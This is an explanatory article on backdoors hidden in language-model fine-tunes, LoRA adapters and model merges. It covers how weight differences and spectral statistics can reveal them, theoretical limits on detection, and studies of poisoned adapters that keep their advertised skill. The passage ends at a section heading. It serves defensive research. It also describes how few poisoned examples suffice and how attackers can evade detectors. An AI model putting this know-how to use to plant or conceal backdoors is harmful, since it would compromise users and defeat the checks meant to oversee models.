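# Backdoors hidden in genuine fine-tunes, LoRA adapters and model merges: what weight comparison can detect

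## What fine-tunes, adapters and merges change in a model's weights

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that an attacker chose and that appears only when a trigger is present. The model otherwise works as advertised. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or some other condition of the input.

Most users adapt a published language model to their task, or download a version that somebody else has adapted, rather than train one from scratch. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) puts the number of community-uploaded adapters on hubs such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands, and notes that users often deploy them after little more than a quick sanity check. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, lists backdoor poisoning as an integrity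 violation and model poisoning as a supply chain attack.

The publisher's starting model is usually also public, so a user can subtract its weights from those of the adapted version and see every weight that changed. How much these changes reveal about a backdoor depends on how adaptation without a backdoor changes the same weights.

### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

A language model's weights are numbers, most of them in large matrices, with several matrices in each layer. A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The base model is the published model from which a fine-tune, adapter or merge claims to start. Fine-tuning continues the training of that model on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers, and shifts the weights a little. For one matrix, the weight difference is

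ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base).

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that the outputs of the original and fine-tuned versions of a matrix differ by exactly ΔW times the input. ΔW therefore contains every change fine-tuning made to that matrix, but its parts are not labelled by purpose.

In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on example answers made only small changes, typically no more than 0.002 per weight, whereas continued training on general text could quickly bring the changes to around 0.03. They also set 90% of the fine-tuning changes to zero at random, and 99% in some models, and lost little performance after scaling up the rest to compensate. Honest fine-tunes therefore contain many changes with no evident purpose, so a defender cannot treat every such change as a warning sign.

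### LoRA and rank

Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of every weight. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that means about 350 gigabytes for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way: freeze the base model's matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the weight difference:

ΔW = BA, so that the output becomes W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base when training begins. In practice, a fixed scaling factor also multiplies BA, and anyone who reconstructs ΔW from a published adapter has to include it.

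A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices B and A hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is less than 0.8% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. A file of that size, called a LoRA adapter, is easy to share, and many fine-tunes now circulate in this form.

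Rank also limits what the update can do, because BAx is always a mixture of the r columns of B. A rank-16 adapter can therefore change a matrix's output in only 16 independent directions out of a possible 4,096. Legitimate tasks often need fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted the same two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 at different ranks and tested the model on turning questions into database queries. Accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They warn that a very low rank will not be enough for every task, such as one in a language the base model barely knows. But an adapter for a simple task may have directions to spare, so a low rank does not rule out a backdoor.

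A publisher can also add the adapter's update to the base weights and upload the full-size result, W₀ + BA. A user who has the base model can still recover BA, apart from rounding error, by subtracting W₀.

### Singular values

Most weight-based detectors start by breaking ΔW into simpler pieces. The tool is singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of separate actions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

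Each action has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value. Input that points along v comes out along u, scaled by σ. By convention, the strongest action comes first. A rank-16 matrix has exactly 16 singular values above zero.

Spectral statistics summarize these strengths. If an update's singular values are 6, 3 and 1, the largest is 60% of their total. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the largest is 40%, and the update is more evenly spread. A defender can compute this share for every matrix without running the model.

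Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the strongest directions of ΔW correspond to newly acquired behaviours, which makes them a sensible place to look for a backdoor. But the advertised skill is also a newly acquired behaviour, and the decomposition doesn't identify which behaviour a direction corresponds to. The backdoor's direction also may not be the strongest. In one poisoned model they studied, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

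The training method also affects how the weights change. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, decomposed whole weight matrices before and after benign fine-tuning. Models trained with LoRA had strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that were unlike any in the base model. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them among their ten strongest directions. The difference shrank at high rank, and a rank-2048 LoRA update trained on mathematics looked much like full fine-tuning. A strong, unfamiliar direction may therefore mean only that the publisher used LoRA, and a detector calibrated only on full fine-tunes could mistake it for tampering.

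### Task vectors and merges

The same subtraction works for a whole model at once. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, list all the weights as one long vector θ and define the task vector

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base).

A task vector τ is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Adding λτ to the base model gives the fine-tuned model at λ = 1 and a weaker version of it at λ = 0.5. Subtracting τ from the base model can suppress what the model learned in fine-tuning. Training GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Vectors from different tasks can also be added to the same model. Models with two image-classification vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models.

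A model merge applies this to several fine-tunes of one base model, without further training. In the general form that *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses, each contributor gets its own weight:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ.

Plain averaging of n models sets every λ to 1/n. If one of five models has a backdoor, averaging them shrinks the weight changes behind it to a fifth of their original size and combines them with four unrelated updates.

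Two common refinements are TIES and DARE. TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), drops the small changes in each task vector, picks for each weight the sign with the larger total movement, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE, which Yu and colleagues used in their deletion experiment, drops each change with probability p, multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p), and then merges as usual.

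Merging involves no training, so a user who has the source models and the exact merge method and settings, including the random seed for DARE, can rebuild the merge and compare the weights. A match shows that nobody added anything at the merging stage, but one of the source models could still contain a backdoor. A fine-tune cannot be checked this way.

### Backdoors and how researchers score them

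Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, write a backdoored model as a function with two cases:

f(x) = normal output, if x does not contain the trigger;
f(x) = the attacker's output, if it does.

A publisher usually installs a backdoor with poisoned examples, which are training examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's preferred answer. The publisher mixes them into otherwise clean data, so a single training run teaches the model both the task and the backdoor.

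*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions from the user. The poisoned version agrees with those suggestions when the prompt opens with a certain phrase. Attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears, was close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on the advertised task when no trigger is present, stayed at about 0.88. This was in line with an unpoisoned model, so ordinary testing would have given the owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

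A model with no backdoor can still have an attack success rate above zero. Lelle worked with a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as injections, meaning text that tries to hijack another model's instructions. An attack succeeded when the filter labeled an injection containing the trigger as harmless. An adapter trained with no poisoned examples still labeled one injection in 60 as harmless by mistake. Low attack success rates should be compared with that baseline.

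In weight terms, *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines the backdoor vector as the backdoored weights minus the weights of a clean fine-tune for the same task. It follows by subtraction that

poisoned task vector = clean task vector + backdoor vector.

This equation describes the detection problem, but a user cannot solve it because they see only the left-hand side. Separating the terms on the right requires the clean twin, which is available in a laboratory but not on a hub. Even in a laboratory, this separation is imperfect. Two honest training runs with different random seeds end at different weights, so part of any measured backdoor vector can be ordinary variation between runs.

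Most detectors give each model a score and flag those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign models that it flags. Suppose three poisoned adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign ones score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.55, the detector flags two of the three poisoned adapters, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the four benign ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags all three poisoned adapters but also half of the benign ones.

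AUC, short for area under the curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores above a randomly chosen benign one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the poisoned adapter scores higher in ten of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 1.0 means that some threshold would have separated that particular collection without error, but it doesn't specify the threshold, which a user needs to classify a single unfamiliar adapter.

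### Who controls what

Lelle gives the most detailed threat model, the list of what each side can do and know. The attacker is the publisher, who chooses the training data and procedure, can test the result as often as needed before release, and writes the description that accompanies it. The publisher cannot alter the user's own software or the base model, whose files anyone can verify by hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.

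The user has the base model, the published weights and the advertised purpose, but not the training data, and does not know whether there is a trigger or what it is. Researchers make different assumptions about what else the defender has or knows.

| Work | What the defender has | Does the defender run the suspect model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Base and adapter weights, the claimed task, optionally a trusted clean adapter | Yes, or examines weights alone |
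| Sun and colleagues | Adapter weights, and a detector already trained on labelled adapters | No |
| Khilar | Suspect and base weights, plus a few clean fine-tunes of the same base | No |
| Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* | Suspect and base weights | For some methods |

These differences affect how far a result carries over to practice. For instance, an ordinary user is unlikely to have a collection of labelled poisoned adapters. Experiments also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Many assume a publisher who poisons the data without trying to evade detection. An informed attacker knows the detector and shapes the weights to pass it, and theoretical results show limits on what any detector can achieve against the strongest attackers of this kind.

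### Why a declared fine-tune is harder to check than a copy

A user can easily check an upload described as an unmodified copy of a base model, because its weights should match the base model's exactly. Any difference is suspicious until the uploader explains it, for example as a conversion to lower numerical precision that the user can repeat.

A declared fine-tune has to differ from its base model, and comparing the two cannot by itself show whether the difference is harmful. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that testing a detection method only against the base model cannot show whether it finds the backdoor or merely the fine-tuning. They therefore trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger near the top of the vocabulary in several backdoored models, but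 it ranked the trigger just as high in a control. The ranking therefore showed that the model had learned to respond to the trigger phrase, but not whether the phrase did any harm.

Khilar ran into the same problem when he measured how strongly a fine-tune's weight difference acts on each token, or word fragment, in the vocabulary. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model correlated at +0.78. Most of what the raw measurement picked up came from the base model and would have appeared in any fine-tune of it, poisoned or not. To correct for this, he took the same measurement on a handful of clean fine-tunes and scored the suspect by how far it departed from that baseline. Without the baseline, the method recovered no triggers.

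## When poisoned and honest weight differences can be told apart in principle

Let P be the distribution of weight differences from honest fine-tunes and Q the distribution from poisoned ones. A detector that works from weights has to decide whether a given difference came from P or Q. This is a hypothesis test, so the best any detector can do depends only on how much P and Q overlap.

### Overlap and error rates

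A yes-or-no detector divides all possible weight differences into those it flags and those it passes. If A is the set it flags, its true positive rate is Q(A), the probability that a poisoned weight difference falls in A. Its false positive rate is P(A). Total variation distance, written d here, is the largest gap between the two that any choice of A can produce:

d = the maximum of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets A.

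It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. It follows at once that

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ d.

Suppose 50% of honest adapters score low on some measure, 30% medium and 20% high, while for poisoned adapters the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Flagging only the high scorers catches 40% of poisoned adapters but also flags 20% of honest ones. Flagging the medium scorers as well raises those figures to 70% and 50%. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, and no other rule based on this measure widens it, so d is 0.2. At this d, a detector that flags 1% of honest adapters can catch at most 21% of poisoned ones.

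The same limit caps AUC. If we plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, AUC is the area under the curve. The curve cannot rise above the false positive rate plus d, or above 1. The part of the unit square that stays out of reach is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − d, so

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = 1/2 + d − d²/2.

For d = 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.68. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived this bound for detectors of machine-written text and constructed a pair of distributions for which a detector reaches it. Other pairs fall short of the bound. For example, the three-level score above has an AUC of only 0.63.

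*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, points out that AUC gives evidence in one direction only. A high AUC, measured on enough adapters, proves that the populations differ; an AUC of 0.9 is possible only if d is at least 0.55. But when AUC is near 0.5, d may be small or the detector may have measured the wrong thing.

### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

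The claim that poisoned updates are indistinguishable from honest ones can mean three quite different things.

Poisoned and honest adapters may match on only one chosen statistic, such as the distribution of the share held by the largest singular value. They could still differ in many other ways, since two updates that both have singular values of 6, 3 and 1 can respond to completely different inputs. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example that uses training data instead of weights. The detector projects each data point onto a fixed direction and checks whether the results follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction poisons the 150-point training set at a rate of one half. This changes the classifier's decisions, but the projected values still pass the test (p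 = 0.24). A test along another direction could have caught the change.

Summarizing the weights can lose information but never add any. Any rule that uses a summary is also a rule on the full weights, because the summary is computed from them, so the best rule on the full weights must be at least as good. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) uses it to prove a limit for models that rank stocks. With equal numbers of both cases, no test on a summary score can exceed an accuracy of (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance between the full data distributions.

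The inequality compares the best possible rules when P and Q are already known. A working detector has to learn its rule from examples, and a summary can help a great deal with that. Even a small adapter has far too many weights for a detector to learn from a few hundred example adapters which combinations matter.

A stronger claim of indistinguishability is that no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing, where "efficient" means that the running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. P and Q may still be far apart, but finding the difference would take an impractical amount of computation. The strongest claim covers every test, however much computing power it uses, and requires d itself to be close to zero. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that meet these stronger standards in special kinds of model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*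 (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) presents one that no test can reliably detect, but that backdoor needs a frozen random first layer, which a LoRA adapter does not have.

An attack that evades a spectral detector establishes indistinguishability only under that detector's statistic. Another detector may still catch it.

### A model of weak and strong signals

Nobody knows P and Q for real adapters well enough to calculate d, but a simple model gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose that a detector's score follows a normal distribution among honest adapters, and that poisoning moves the mean without changing the spread. Let s be the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation among honest updates. Now draw one poisoned and one honest adapter at random. In units of the honest spread, the difference between their scores has mean s and standard deviation √2, so

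AUC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Shift s | AUC | Largest possible gap between true and false positive rates | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 75% |

Even with an AUC of 0.92, a detector misses more than 60% of poisoned adapters at a 1% false positive rate. On a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters, that false positive rate would still produce thousands of false alarms.

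A detector can combine several weak features. If k features vary independently among honest adapters, and poisoning shifts each by s standard deviations, adding them up multiplies the shift by k but the spread only by √k, so the combined shift is s√k standard deviations. For example, a single feature with s = 0.26 has an AUC of 0.57, while sixteen such features have a combined shift of 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 and an AUC near 0.77.

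*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes a similar argument for machine-written text. It argues that total variation distance grows with the number of independent samples, so a small difference becomes detectable with enough text from the same source. But an adapter's user usually has only one suspect file, and its features are rarely independent. A higher learning rate, for instance, can enlarge the update in many layers at once. If every pair of the sixteen features had a correlation of 0.3, the combined shift would be about 0.44 instead of 1.04, and the AUC would be about 0.62. Even an unlimited number of such features would not raise the AUC above about 0.63.

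Correlation can also help the defender. If two features rise and fall together in honest adapters, and poisoning moves only one of them, the defender can use the other to estimate the value the first would have had without poisoning. Two features that look weak separately may then detect poisoning well together. The normal model also leaves out poisoning that changes the spread or shape of a score but not its mean. The model is most useful for interpreting the shifts and spreads measured in controlled experiments.

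### Which honest population?

The formulas above take P as given. In practice the defender has to decide which fine-tunes belong to the honest population, and this choice affects the result because the honest spread is the denominator of s. Suppose a certain kind of poisoning gives s = 1 against clean adapters trained for the same task in the same way. Against a mixed collection of adapters with four times the spread, the same poisoning would give s = 0.25, and the AUC would fall from 0.76 to 0.57.

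Honest publishers have good reasons to use different settings. *PLoRA* (2025), a paper on training many adapters at once, notes that LoRA's performance is highly sensitive to rank and scaling factor, and that supervised instruction tuning often benefits from higher ranks than reinforcement learning does.

These settings change the same spectral statistics that a detector might use. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on one language task and varied only the learning rate. Higher rates produced more intruder dimensions, which are strong directions that resemble nothing in the base model. To explain this, *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) proposes that each layer has a critical update strength, which depends on the base model's singular values, and that an intruder appears when the update exceeds it. The type of training also affects these statistics. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics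 of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines why the two methods produce adapters with different effective ranks, meaning roughly how many directions carry the update. All its experiments use rank 16 and the same prompts and batch size for each method.

Detection is much easier when the defender can hold all of this constant. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that orders an image classifier from a training company. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so honest models should differ only because of chance factors such as the random seed. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own and checks whether the delivered model behaves more like the clean ones or the poisoned ones.

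Berta and colleagues report the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is the quantity that d limits. With ordinary training and the test images as inputs, this difference was 0.86 on both of their main datasets, equivalent to two mistakes among 28 models. When the authority ordered models that were trained to resist small changes to their inputs, several versions of the method made no mistakes. The samples are small and the method compares outputs, not weights, but the results show how far apart poisoned and honest models can be when honest variation is small. Someone who downloads an adapter, however, has neither the training data nor a training recipe they can trust.

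The publisher can also choose which honest population to imitate. Let P_c be the distribution for honest fine-tunes of kind c, and Q_a the distribution for poisoning method a. For every combination,

true positive rate against a ≤ false positive rate on c + d(P_c, Q_a).

If a detector has to keep false alarms below 1% for every kind of honest weight difference, the detection rate it can guarantee is at most 1% plus the smallest distance between any honest kind and any poisoning method. One close pair keeps this limit low, even if every other pair is far apart. For example, a poisoned adapter might stand out among honest ones trained at a low learning rate but look ordinary among those trained at a high rate.

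A defender can narrow the comparison using facts in the file, such as the adapter's rank and which matrices it changes, and can train clean adapters for the advertised task. But the defender must rely on the publisher's claims about the learning rate and training data. Some detection research does not address this problem. For example, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) generally assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the detector.

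### Detecting a backdoor without knowing the attacker

Pichler and colleagues ask whether one detector could work against every attacker. In their setup, the attacker may replace some of the training examples with poisoned ones, and a standard algorithm then trains a model on the resulting data. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples. Clean and poisoned models are equally common, so random guessing is wrong half the time.

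They begin with a detector that has much more help. It sees the training set itself and knows the distributions of both clean and poisoned examples. The best such detector has an error rate of exactly

1/2 − D/2,

where D is the total variation distance between a clean training set and a partly poisoned one. This is often small. If 1% of 10,000 examples come from the attacker, and those examples look nothing like clean ones, the detector will almost always be right.

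Detection is hard because the defender doesn't know what the poison looks like. Pichler and colleagues prove that if examples can take infinitely many values, no detector can guarantee an error rate below one half against every attacker. This holds even if the detector has the training data and the exact clean distribution. Training computes the weights from the data, so a detector that has only the weights cannot do better.

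When the number of possible examples is finite, the training set needed for a guarantee grows roughly with the square root of that number. Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum size for an error rate of 10%, assuming that clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap (d of at least 0.999). The minimum was about ten examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and 10^3697 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The same formula gives more than 10^233 for texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

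The proof resembles the birthday problem. Clean examples are spread evenly over a huge set of values, and the attacker draws poisoned ones from a secret, smaller subset. The poisoned training set looks like a clean one until some value repeats, and repeats are rare while the number of examples is well below the square root of the subset's size.

This result applies to a detector that must handle every possible clean distribution and every possible poison, including artificial ones that would make no useful backdoor. An adapter's user can narrow these possibilities, because the training data were probably natural text for a stated task. Pichler and colleagues note that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attacker. They also prove that if clean examples are enough to learn to recognize unusual data, a detector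 with the training set can do almost as well as one that knows the clean and poisoned distributions, though an adapter's user rarely has the training set.

In other respects, the theoretical model is too favorable to the defender. It assumes independent training examples and a standard algorithm, but the publisher of an adapter controls the whole procedure and can edit the weights directly. It also counts any model trained on poisoned data as backdoored, even if the trigger doesn't work, so some of these models would be harmless in practice.

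Pichler and colleagues also objected that almost all the defences they looked at reported results only for backdoored models, with no false positive rate. A true positive rate alone is not evidence of detection, since a detector that flags every model scores 100%.

### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task. Instead of judging a whole model in advance, the defender looks at one input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

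1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

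A defender with unlimited computing power fails with probability proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, as long as that product is small. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels, so it measures how flexible the class is. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the defence is reliable only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million.

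Backdoors that affect fewer inputs are easier to catch, because the defender can relearn the function. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, learns a new function from those labels, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare, the samples almost never include an input it affects, so the majority answer matches the honest function's output. When the suspect model disagrees with the majority, the input is probably a trigger.

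When computing power is limited, an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that its description does not reveal the change. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defender can check how deep in the tree the input ends up. This defence reads the model's structure without relearning the function, so it is the closest of these results to weight inspection, though a decision tree is far simpler than a language model.

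The random-trigger assumption fails most clearly for an adapter, because the publisher chooses the trigger. Christiano and colleagues say that an attacker with this choice could insert an undetectable backdoor too easily. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) compares the game with its own model and finds that, in the game, the attacker's control over the function makes defence harder, while the lack of control over the trigger makes it easier. The positive results also concern a check on each input while the model runs, so they do not guarantee that anyone can recognize a poisoned weight difference before deployment.

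### When poisoned data is the only way in

The scrambled circuits require an attacker who can write any function into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples has less freedom. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with an equal number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.

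Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a secret rule that training could learn, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94 when the attackers had 10,000 trigger examples. The defenders' models scored 0.85 to 0.93. For a much harder rule, both sides' models scored about 0.5, so the attack failed too.

The argument assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which a user with an unfamiliar adapter does not have. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger rule is not the same as detecting a backdoor. In one experiment the defender found candidate triggers by searching the backdoored model, which worked for simple triggers but mostly failed for the most complex ones. The search also used the attacker's intended output, which a user would not normally know. The theorem does not cover a publisher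 who edits the weights directly.

Some theorists have tried to remove backdoors without detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), the defender queries the suspect model and uses its outputs to build a clean one. This is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch, and the paper shows that for data in general it saves at most a constant factor. The approach needs a task with a suitably simple structure. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives as examples tasks where the clean classifier is a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. Nobody has shown that a fine-tuned language model is simple in this sense.

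## Poisoning ordinary fine-tunes under controlled conditions

Researchers can train the same useful fine-tune with and without poison and measure, on a small scale, how far the poisoned weight differences lie from the clean ones. Nobody knows this distance for fine-tunes on public hubs. Researchers can also test whether the backdoor harms the advertised skill enough to give a user reason to inspect the weights. If it ruined the skill, people would soon stop using the adapter.

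### Would a user notice?

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that users have a reason to download adapters from unknown publishers, because adapters are small, quick to try and offer a skill the base model lacks. They are responding to a common objection to backdoor research, that nobody would download a stranger's model when reputable developers offer tested ones. They tested adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on tasks in commonsense reasoning, medicine and programming. When they merged a backdoor into adapters already trained for such tasks, both the skill and the backdoor survived to what they call a reasonable level.

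In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, the first version of this work, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared clean and backdoored adapters for Llama 2 7B. On a mathematics test, the base model scored 27.7%, a clean adapter 30.2%, and two backdoored adapters 29.3% and 29.9%. One of those two inserted a company's name into 92.5% of its answers on a certain subject, which the clean adapter never did. On a programming test, a clean adapter scored 19.8% and two other backdoored adapters scored 22.0% and 19.4%. The poisoned examples amounted to only 1% to 2% of the ordinary training data. All four backdoored adapters beat the base model, so a user who tried one would have found it useful.

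In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) made backdoored versions of adapters that other people had published, without access to the original training data. The table gives results for four of the six adapters they tested. Each task has its own score, such as accuracy for the safety classifier and a text-quality measure for the chatbot. The last column gives the false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still produced the backdoor behaviour.

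| Adapter's task | Task score, clean | Task score, backdoored | Attack success rate | False trigger rate, clean and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | 0.93 | 0.95 | 82% | 5% and 7% |
| General chatbot | 0.83 | 0.82 | 78% | 0% and 35% |
| Masking personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 77% | 0% and 18% |
| Answering medical questions | 0.65 | 0.64 | 67% | 0% and 34% |

The largest loss in task score was 1.4 points, and two of the scores went up slightly. False triggers are a more promising sign for a defender, because three of the four backdoored adapters misbehaved on a substantial share of inputs that had no trigger. Two simpler attacks in the comparison had higher false trigger rates on every task, up to 78% for the chatbot. A third simpler attack had lower rates on two tasks, 3% for masking personal data and 9% for medical questions, but its backdoors worked only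 31% and 21% of the time on those tasks. False triggers became rarer as inputs grew less similar to the trigger, so an ordinary user might see few of them, and the task scores barely reflect them.

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakLoRA*, point out that earlier attacks had concentrated on attack success and neglected performance on the ordinary tasks that make people download an adapter. The two goals interfere with each other in training. Their method improved on earlier LoRA attacks by 16.0% in attack success and by an average of 16.5% on several ordinary tasks. Because these gains are measured against other attacks, they show that attackers can reduce the conflict between the goals, but they don't show how close the result comes to a clean adapter.

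### How much poison it takes

A few poisoned examples can backdoor a model even when the rest of a large dataset is honest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

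Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, and adding clean data made little difference.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour learned from scratch, and a fine-tune can need far fewer poisoned examples. More generally, the percentage of poisoned examples is a poor guide to risk. A publisher with a large, useful dataset may need no more of them than one with a small dataset. With the larger dataset, honest training would account for more of the weight difference, which could make the poison's share harder to find. Souly and colleagues measured the models' behaviour but not their weights, so they did not test this.

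### Why LoRA training leaves an old backdoor in place

A backdoor may also come from a poisoned base model, even when an honest publisher trains a clean adapter for it. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested this with three models, two kinds of trigger and three text-classification datasets. Before clean LoRA training, every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. Afterwards, attack success was still between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations.

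Full fine-tuning did better, cutting attack success to 9% in the best case. But on one dataset, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the rate stayed at 98% or above for every model and trigger.

The usual explanation for LoRA's weakness is its low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the strength and direction of the update matter more. Their proof concerns a single linear classifier. Let σ_base be the largest singular value of the poisoned base matrix and σ_Δ that of the LoRA update. The argument has three steps:

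1. On an input with the trigger, the base matrix favours the attacker's label over the correct one by an amount proportional to bσ_base, where b measures how strong the backdoor is.
2. The update favours the correct label by an amount proportional to at least aσ_Δ. Here a is the update's support for the correct label on clean inputs, minus the most that the trigger can change that support.
3. If a scaling factor s multiplies the update, the correct label is certain to win once saσ_Δ exceeds bσ_base.

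Provided that a is positive, the backdoor stops working when

s > (b/a) × (σ_base/σ_Δ).

For example, if b is 0.5, a is 0.25, and the base matrix's largest singular value is 20 times the update's, s has to exceed 40. The four public adapters in the table above used scaling factors between 1 and 4.

Measurements on real models fit this account. The largest singular values of LoRA updates were far below those of the base weights in every layer examined. One reason is that the poisoned models could already do much of the task, so LoRA made only small updates. One model scored 86% on its new dataset before any fine-tuning. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished update, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. Very large scaling also damaged clean accuracy. Scaling did not change the rank, which supports the claim that rank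 alone is not the obstacle. However, a proof about one linear layer can only be a rough guide to a whole language model.

Weight comparison can't detect a backdoor that was already in the base model. Both versions contain the backdoor, so subtracting the base model's weights cancels it out. The adapter's ΔW contains only the effects of benign training, and a detector that passes the adapter is correct about it. Checking the base model's hash doesn't help either, since it confirms only that the user has the same file as everyone else.

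### One classifier, trained with and without poison

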